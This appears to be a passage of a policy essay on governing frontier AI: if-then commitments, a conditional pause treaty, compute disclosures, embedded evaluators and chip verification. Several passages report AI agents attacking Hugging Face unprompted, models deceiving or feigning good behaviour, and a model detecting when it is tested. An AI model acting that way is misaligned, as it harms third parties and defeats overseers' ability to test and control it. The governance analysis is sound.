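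Under the company policies of 2024, each company decided for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, sometimes after informing its board. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that this gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky expected the system to need qualified outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

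He also thinks that if-then commitments suit only some dangers and work best against a few large catastrophes that people can prevent. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be too hard to specify in advance, and governments may do better to watch for it and react.

### From company promises to proposals for law

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, on what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic adopted one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. The companies differed in how much they decided in advance. OpenAI graded the risk that remained after safeguards, and allowed deployment only if that risk was "medium" or below and further development only if it was "high" or below. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but would choose the safeguards case by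 case.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The same year, a paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended if-then commitments, and Karnofsky published his Carnegie paper in September. His December follow-up reported significant interest in such commitments from governments and industry leaders (Karnofsky, 2024). Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, described the company policies as conditional red lines that give firms a roadmap for keeping their security in step with their models.

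In the example timeline in Karnofsky's September paper, companies would experiment for a year or two, then formal standards and audits would follow. Policymakers might have tested commitments to write into law as soon as about two years later, which would be around now. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not go that far, because none of them requires a specified safeguard before a model exceeds a specified capability.

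Meanwhile, companies' promises have become looser. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from a list of capabilities and matching safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. It also began publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One reason for the changes was that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected.

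In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky defends the revision, which he led while working at Anthropic. He now thinks binding promises are harder to get right than he had supposed, and that a bad one can divert a company's safety staff from more important work. He adds that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the original policies. On this account, a strict if-then commitment, under which a developer actually stops, has to come from a rule that binds everyone.

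OpenAI has also moved towards public rules. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release, once the government has the capacity for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would run the evaluation. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Evaluation would therefore be compulsory, but the developer would decide how to respond to the results. The trigger in OpenAI's November proposal would make the response compulsory too.

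### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues end their review of treaty proposals by proposing their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would place any model whose training exceeds a compute threshold under close oversight, and would stop the model's development if the risk were found to be unacceptable.

AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would test models at intervals during development, with access to at least some of the models' inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a stated level. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that its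 development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective. Unlike several earlier proposals, this one would not let an international laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else.

Scholefield and colleagues do not say how much risk is unacceptable, so the treaty's members would still have to negotiate a limit, and the treaty's effect would depend heavily on it. Their example of a numerical standard is the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the frequency of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. The AI Futures Project's illustrative maximum of 1 per cent per month comes to about 11 per cent per year, more than a thousand times as much, and for a far worse outcome. Institutes that applied anything like the nuclear standard would presumably stop every model that had a realistic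 chance of escaping human control, while those that applied the looser one might stop very few.

It also depends on who does the testing. The deepest tests require security clearances and full access to a model, so an institute may only be able to run them on models developed in its own country. The other members would then have to accept its results. In effect, the American institute would decide whether to pause American companies, and a Chinese body would do the same for Chinese companies. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Each government would have to report any result that would halt its own industry, and trust its rival when the rival reported no such result.

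### Thresholds for automated AI research

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for IFP, applies conditional limits to the automation of AI research. It finds good evidence that AI systems are taking over research tasks inside AI companies, but weaker evidence that this is speeding up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration by August 2026. IFP does not think the automation so far justifies a slowdown.

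IFP would have the government identify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, making the models safer or strengthening society's defences. The AI Futures Project's compute allocation rule moves resources in much the same direction, but IFP would wait until a threshold was crossed. Even then, progress might be much faster than it is today. IFP wants to avoid daily jumps like the one that Claude Mythos brought in cybersecurity.

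IFP's proposal is weaker than a full if-then commitment. IFP wants CAISI to develop the thresholds now but does not ask the government or the companies to commit to carrying out the resulting plan. Crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving resources. IFP sees the main value in the planning itself, because officials and companies would have thought about what to do before they had to act.

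In the meantime it recommends 23 preparatory measures, chosen by five criteria. Each measure should:

1. aim only at AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous;
4. avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
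5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

One measure would give CAISI at least \$84 million a year and let it place staff inside the frontier companies. Another would have CAISI write guidelines that define the thresholds, the level of human oversight that automated research requires, and the split of resources between capabilities and safety. A third would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, which would be useful against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI.

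The DNA measure also shows that a threshold depends on society's defences as well as on the model. If terrorists cannot buy the materials for a weapon, expert advice from an AI is less dangerous, and society can tolerate a more capable model. IFP therefore expects better defences to raise the level at which pacing becomes necessary.

Fist and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially since governments may regulate badly. The third criterion reflects that doubt and makes the list easy to support. But it also excludes any expensive preparation that would be useful only if the danger were real, and that may rule out some necessary safeguards.

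### Who must prove danger, and who must be ready

An if-then commitment seems to put the burden of proof on those who fear harm, because development continues until somebody shows that a model has the dangerous capability. Inconclusive tests therefore favour the developer. Scholefield and colleagues describe two responses. Luca Righetti accepts that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests that would convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as is common in other high-risk industries.

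Supporters of conditional limits can reply that the burden of proof depends on how a limit is worded. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes have to be convinced that a model above the compute threshold poses no unacceptable risk, so doubt counts against the developer. A buffer has a similar effect, because safeguards become compulsory before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

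This reply works, but it makes the position less of a compromise. Miotti and Wasil would ideally require developers to explain how their systems reach conclusions, but they concede that developers cannot currently do this. Early safety cases may instead argue that a model is too weak to do harm, but that argument fails once the model becomes capable. If developers must prove that a model is safe and nobody knows how, the treaty amounts to a ban above some level of capability. If regulators must prove that it is dangerous and the tests stay inconclusive, there is no limit. A conditional promise can unite people with different forecasts only if they expect the tests to give a clear answer.

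Another objection is that promising to use a safeguard does not oblige anyone to have it ready. One version, which appears alongside *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an early public case for the treaty, describes the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The standard reply is that the commitment creates pressure to prepare, since a company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years, and would have to stop there without the safeguard, has a strong reason to start work now. Karnofsky believes this pressure made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. He saw much less pressure at the next level, which would have required protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. That goal looked so distant that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope.

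Some safeguards therefore need a trigger of their own for starting work. If a capability doubles every $d$ months and the safeguard takes $s$ months to build, work has to begin when the capability is at

$$2^{-s/d}$$

of the dangerous level. IFP puts the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities at about five months. A safeguard that took twenty months to build would then have to be under way when models were at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. At that point they might look harmless, and the people asking companies to pay for the safeguard would have the least evidence to offer.

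*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* questions whether people would honour such a promise. It suggests that someone drafting one in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI ever appeared to deceive people or feigned good behaviour. Models have since done so, or nearly so, and development has continued. No one broke a promise, because none had been made, and a supporter could take the episode as a reason to write the conditions down. "Appears to deceive" would also be a poor trigger, because it covers a curiosity in a laboratory test as well as a real threat. But people seem to get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. A written threshold cannot stop them from moving the line, but it makes the change obvious.

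## The case for building monitoring and verification first

A written threshold, a cap on compute or a halt in training does little good if only the company that violates it can tell. Advocates of building monitoring and verification first would therefore start with records, auditors and inspectors, and settle the limits later.

Larsen and Dean give a general reason for this order. Any rule that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as compute or the labour of researchers and AI agents, or impose a safeguard that makes those inputs less productive, such as avoiding "neuralese" (model reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read). A company could evade either kind of rule by obeying it on most of its chips and ignoring it on the rest. Whichever limit a government chooses, someone will have to account for all the chips, so early work on that accounting is unlikely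 to be wasted.

Monitoring is also useful if it never leads to capability limits. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If his count is right, most of the evidence about how often such incidents happen was inside the company, and even regulators who want no limits would want that evidence.

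Rival states have the strongest reason to insist on checks. Suppose that a state gains $v$ from a limit that both sides keep and loses $l$ if the other side cheats undetected, which happens with probability $q$. Joining is worthwhile only if

$$(1-q)\,v > q\,l, \quad\text{or}\quad q < \frac{v}{v+l}.$$

If being overtaken would be ten times as bad as mutual restraint would be good, $q$ must be below one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. Leaders who expect the winner of the race to take everything will put $l$ much higher. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". A president who believes that should refuse any limit that leaves even a small chance of his rival cheating, and monitoring is the obvious way to reduce that chance.

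### Accounting for a company's compute

Larsen and Dean's scheme, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, begins with a log of every job. Each entry gives the job's chip-hours and, depending on the kind of job, details such as the user, chip type, model, data and whether the output feeds into training.

The company then uses AI systems and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities research. The definition is deliberately broad and covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models in support of any of these. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from the jobs that fall outside the definition.

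The next step, converting chip-hours into a common unit such as hours on an H100, can change the measured share of compute going to each activity. For example, a company might use 750,000 hours on H100s and 250,000 hours on a newer chip that does three times as much work per hour. If it did all its capabilities research on the newer chips, that research would account for 25 per cent of its raw chip-hours but 50 per cent of its compute measured in H100-hours.

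The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work. It then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them. The published figures would look roughly like this, first for Larsen and Dean's illustrative company as it is and then after a shift away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
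|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.) About 2 per cent of the compute for customers produces text that the company later trains on, and the disclosure counts that portion towards capabilities too, which brings the total after the shift to 20 per cent. Auditors have reason to examine the idle row closely despite its small size, because under a cap of 15 per cent, a company that ran research on chips it reported as idle could exceed the cap by nearly half.

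Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that such a cap, from January 2027, would delay the runaway acceleration of AI research (the "intelligence explosion") by about a year depends on two quantities that nobody knows well. One is how much research slows when it loses compute. The other is how soon the explosion would otherwise come. If the cap makes progress $s$ times slower, and the explosion was $T$ years away when the cap began, the delay is

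$$(s-1)\,T.$$

For the illustrative company, a cut from 64 to 15 per cent leaves capabilities research with less than a quarter of its previous compute. If progress slowed in proportion, $s$ would be about 4.3, and a one-year delay would mean that the explosion would otherwise have been less than four months away. If researchers made up for much of the loss by choosing their experiments better, $s$ might be only 2, and the same delay would mean that the explosion would otherwise have been a year away. This simple version also ignores new chips, which would let research compute grow even at a fixed percentage. Larsen and Dean say that the year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

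The disclosures may outlast the estimate. A company that slowed down could use them to prove it, and its competitors would have less reason to suspect a trick. If a legislature later required a slowdown, it could base the rule on an accounting system that companies had already tested. The main obstacle is that companies consider this information valuable. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. An auditor could see the log while the public saw only five or six percentages, but competitors could still learn something about a company's strategy from those.

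### Evaluators inside the companies

A dishonest company can keep false records, so somebody has to compare them with what its staff and machines actually do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators for this. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. It has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

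Anthropic's original offer to the evaluators was generous. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would get desks, badges and company laptops, could speak to staff directly, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but not findings because they were unfavourable. Infobae also correctly points out that being monitored is not the same as slowing down. Supporters of this order would accept that, since they want monitoring to come first.

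Anthropic committed to the step unilaterally in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Negotiations followed, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

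On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators face tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

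The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard, while METR's arrangement comes fairly close to what Amodei promised.

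OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people in OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.
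- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These are serious investigations, but the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the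 agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondering why they had to.

None of OpenAI's four agreements covers the division of its compute either. Embedded evaluators and compute disclosures would support each other, since evaluators could ask researchers whether jobs logged as safety work really were, but nobody has combined the two yet. OpenAI has published data on how the perplexity of its models has changed over time, which thezvi considers an excellent sign. The data may help outsiders track how fast the models improve, but not how much compute goes into improving them.

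Voluntary access also leaves out companies that don't volunteer, so Amodei (2026) calls for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The first three would make development visible, and the last two would limit it. He presents them as one package, but if a legislature could agree only on the first three, enacting those would create something close to a monitoring-first programme.

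Such a law might still produce reports that tell regulators little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company could not game. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. From the opposite side, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that heavy regulation would stifle new companies that cannot afford to comply. A high compute threshold would answer much of that objection, since small companies would not have to report. The gaming problem is harder to solve, and it is the reason to put people inside the companies as well as collecting their documents.

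### What checks on chips can show

An American auditor can read an American company's logs and question its staff, but a Chinese inspector could not expect the same access to an American data centre, because a few of the files there might be extremely valuable. Verification between rival countries therefore has to show that a rule is being kept while revealing as little else as possible. Researchers have proposed several methods, each of which addresses a different part of the problem.

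| Method | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and site inspections | Who owns the declared chips and where they are | Serial numbers from chipmakers, a duty to report resales, and visits |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Where large data centres are | Sites large enough to stand out |
| Timed replies from chips | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A secret key inside each chip and trusted servers nearby |
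| Signed records made by the chip | What software ran on it and for how long | Hardware that the owner cannot alter and the rival trusts |
| Monitors on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Tamper-resistant devices and secure chips for repeating samples of the work |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Hidden sites and false records | Access to staff, and protection for those who speak |

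Timed replies work because no signal travels faster than light. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther off but cannot make it seem nearer. A check like this would help to settle allegations of smuggling such as those against Megaspeed. It would not reveal who was using the chip, and a company in China could be renting it over the internet.

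Checking use is more difficult. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. Inspectors could look for differences in the traffic between chips, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a much smaller group can serve a customer. Restricting the connections between groups would therefore hinder large training runs without affecting most service to customers, though newer training methods that need less communication would weaken this check.

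To verify particular jobs, inspectors could keep sealed records of the traffic, pick a few at random, and repeat the computation on secure chips to see whether the result matches. They would not need to repeat much of it. If a fraction $f$ of the work is falsely declared, the chance of finding at least one false record in $n$ random samples is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 5 per cent, 60 samples give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false declaration. Misreporting on that scale matters because, under the AI Futures Project's strictest allocation rule, a company could double its capabilities research by misreporting 5 per cent of its chips. The calculation assumes that the records cover every chip and that inspectors recognise any false declaration they sample. Sampling cannot detect an undeclared data centre, which is why the other rows of the table matter.

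Nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these devices. They also need safeguards against abuse, because a government that can see what every large cluster is computing might use that information to spy on companies or punish the ones it dislikes.

### Whether to begin at home or with China

Supporters of monitoring also have to decide whose AI to monitor first. Amodei would start with the AI companies, which would admit evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would require the US government to waive antitrust law, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not go strictly in order and some may be much harder than others.

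The third step has four levels, according to The New Indian Express, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One intermediate level would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei compares this limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and, Infobae reports, considers it at the edge of what is possible. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside. Amodei's sequence therefore leaves the most demanding verification until last, when it has to work between the parties who trust each other least.

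In a 2025 paper, AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a longer institutional path. Countries would first strengthen their domestic rules for models above a compute threshold, requiring risk assessments, approval before training or release, and reports on how data centres are used. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Finally, under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. This restriction gives governments a reason to accept inspection. The incentive is strongest for countries that cannot make their own advanced chips, and weakens as China learns to do without imports. Belfield expects that building the institutions may take years or decades.

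MIRI's path concerns states from the start because its purpose is to reach the halt, led by the US and China, that Scher and colleagues drafted. It has five stages, from declarations to a binding agreement. MIRI presents the path as hypothetical, not as a recommendation, so it would be unfair to read it as advice to wait. In MIRI's view, a government ready to sign the full agreement tomorrow would have no reason to go through the earlier stages.

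The best argument for starting with domestic monitoring is that it doesn't need other countries' consent. The United States can order its own companies to keep logs and admit auditors. That would cover much of the frontier, since, as Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, two American companies dominate it. Mistakes would also be easier to fix. If the first definition of capabilities research proved useless, a domestic regulator could change it without reopening a treaty. And American negotiators would have more to offer China if they could describe a system that already worked in the United States.

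Starting with China makes more sense to those who think fear of China is the main obstacle to slowing down. American officials learn nothing about Chinese data centres from American companies' disclosures. The AI Futures Project and MIRI estimate that the United States could slow down alone for six months to a year before China caught up. Talks would probably take longer than that, which is a reason to open them early. China would also have good reason to distrust a monitoring device that American engineers had designed alone and put inside a chip, so the two countries may have to develop it together from the start.

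Export controls complicate both approaches. The New Indian Express criticizes Amodei for asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. It cites a model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower speeds up to overtake it. According to the model, the follower stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, and restricting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If that is right, evidence about accidents may do more to bring China to an agreement than further chip controls. The White House has taken a step of this kind by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline, which the two governments could use without revealing where their chips are.

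## The case for few binding rules until more is known

People who would build monitoring first usually expect a capability limit to follow, but others doubt that governments should plan one. They think nobody understands the risks of AI well enough to write good rules, and that early rules would protect today's leading companies and give the state powers it would keep. They believe society can adapt through liability, existing law and better defences.

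Advocates of few binding rules disagree about how little the government should do. Some would leave the companies alone, while others would at least require them to disclose how they test their models and report what goes wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept such duties and have made the most developed case against going much further. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to bring great change, but only as fast as people and organisations can put it to use.

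### A risk that nobody can measure

The case for an early limit rests on weighing its drawbacks against the harm of a catastrophe, multiplied by the probability that the limit would prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this calculation for AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters offer personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If one adviser thinks a limit would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and another thinks 0.01, their estimates of its benefit differ by a factor of a thousand, and a government has no good way to choose between them.

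Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of AI takeover to the risk of an asteroid strike. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which further measurements resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind AI takeover hold, so they would put gathering evidence ahead of restricting development. The comparison is a good one, but the astronomers had seven years to take their measurements, and people who want an early limit think the time available for AI may be much shorter.

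Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model would do this, while paying for better defences would not. Public opinion is less divided than this suggests. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. A majority can still be wrong about what it may forbid, but legislators who passed such rules would not be imposing the views of a small minority.

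Early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. A law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" would cover both software that decides claims and software that only reads scanned forms. Caputo has the same worry about the EU's AI Act and recommends more transparency and light burdens while the technology is changing.

### Defences instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to centre on resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock, limit the damage and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on publishing model weights to try to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

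"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that nonproliferation will become harder to enforce and more intrusive, because the techniques for building AI are widely known and training costs keep falling. Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper training method, a society that relied on restriction may have no other defence ready. And if most applications run on a few permitted models, one flaw can affect all of them, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread across many computers in the 2000s.

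The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, gives an encouraging example from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. These tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The paper favors a similar approach to biological weapons, with defensive measures such as DNA screening, which IFP also recommends.

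Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. Advocates of compute controls would answer that frontier AI requires advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip export controls a modest and debatable measure, but point out that a country without the chips can still download open models or use American ones over the internet. They think publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. Controls might therefore delay a dangerous capability long enough for defenders to prepare, but would not stop it from spreading.

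Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whatever AI turns out to be, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. Others, such as encouraging open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so this approach is difficult to reconcile with their own preference for policies that do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong.

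Resilience also requires a lot from governments. Congress would have to fund it, agencies would have to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies would have to improve their security. The May essay acknowledges that the US federal government is bad at this kind of work, and that presidents are tempted by restrictions partly because they can impose them alone.

### State power and the leading companies

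The May essay answered Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson, a journalist, accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. They reply that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it

- restricts people because of expected harm rather than demonstrated harm;
- burdens toolmakers instead of those who misuse the tools;
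- bypasses ordinary legislation, for example by emergency order.

None of these points rules out an intervention, but each means that an intervention needs stronger justification. Voluntary testing before release needs relatively little, while requiring a licence for every new model would need much more.

Advocates of few binding rules mainly fear that government powers to restrict AI will grow. They worry that if restrictions on AI companies fail to contain a capability, officials will ask for control over open models and then over published research, and that the same arguments will later be applied to the next powerful digital technology. Their historical examples are mixed. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. The surveillance powers that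 the FBI acquired after terrorists began using dynamite lasted much longer.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that inspectors' taps on data centres would let governments read almost everything people and businesses do with AI. The plan would guarantee some private use, in which companies keep no record of users' requests, but on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 billion could run without that protection, and at those limits fully private use would get about one-millionth of the total. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that surveillance would probably be worse without a deal because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI. That answers the objection about the small private share, but a government could still sign the deal and later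 drop the privacy rules.

The incumbency argument starts from leading AI companies' own calls for limits. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's claim that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* observes that a pause would partly preserve the leaders' advantage and spare them costly research as they prepare to go public.

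A compute allocation rule could have this effect even if it treated every company equally. If each company may use 5 per cent of its chips for capabilities research, a leader with 1,000,000 chips keeps 50,000 for research and a rival with 200,000 keeps 10,000. The rival could otherwise try to catch up by putting most of its chips into research, but the rule keeps the leader's allowance five times as large. A cap on the absolute number of research chips would avoid this problem, so this is a stronger argument against particular limits than against limits in general.

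### After the incidents of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) because of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents at other companies. They write that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

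They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and consider standards for how companies organise themselves a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) added that slowing change can provide valuable time, but objected to preserving the status quo for its own sake. These positions are much closer to those of moderate pacing advocates than the slogan "normal technology" suggests.

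But they also see the incidents as evidence that change is gradual. The agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted strongly. If dangerous abilities usually arrive with this much warning, waiting is fairly safe. The evidence is weaker for models that can tell when they are being watched. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers could not determine whether it was safe.

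*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct. The essay argues that because AI is so powerful, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. This argument for a light approach depends on rivalry, so a verified agreement with those adversaries would weaken it considerably.

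The Trump administration also bases its position on rivalry. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the government's website, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and promises to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure and lead abroad. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that people must be careful with AI but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He has also tried to curb state AI laws by executive order.

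In practice his administration runs voluntary tests of new models and has a voluntary accord with six companies. But CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders cannot judge the tests or learn much from them. That defeats one of the main purposes of waiting for evidence.

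### Reporting, liability and sandboxes

Requiring companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents, as California's SB 53 does, would supply some of the missing evidence. A regulator that receives many reports can spot a pattern that no single company sees, warn other companies, and write a narrower rule later. Existing public incident databases draw mostly on news stories, so they miss incidents that journalists don't cover. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win enough votes in the new Congress to survive a presidential veto.

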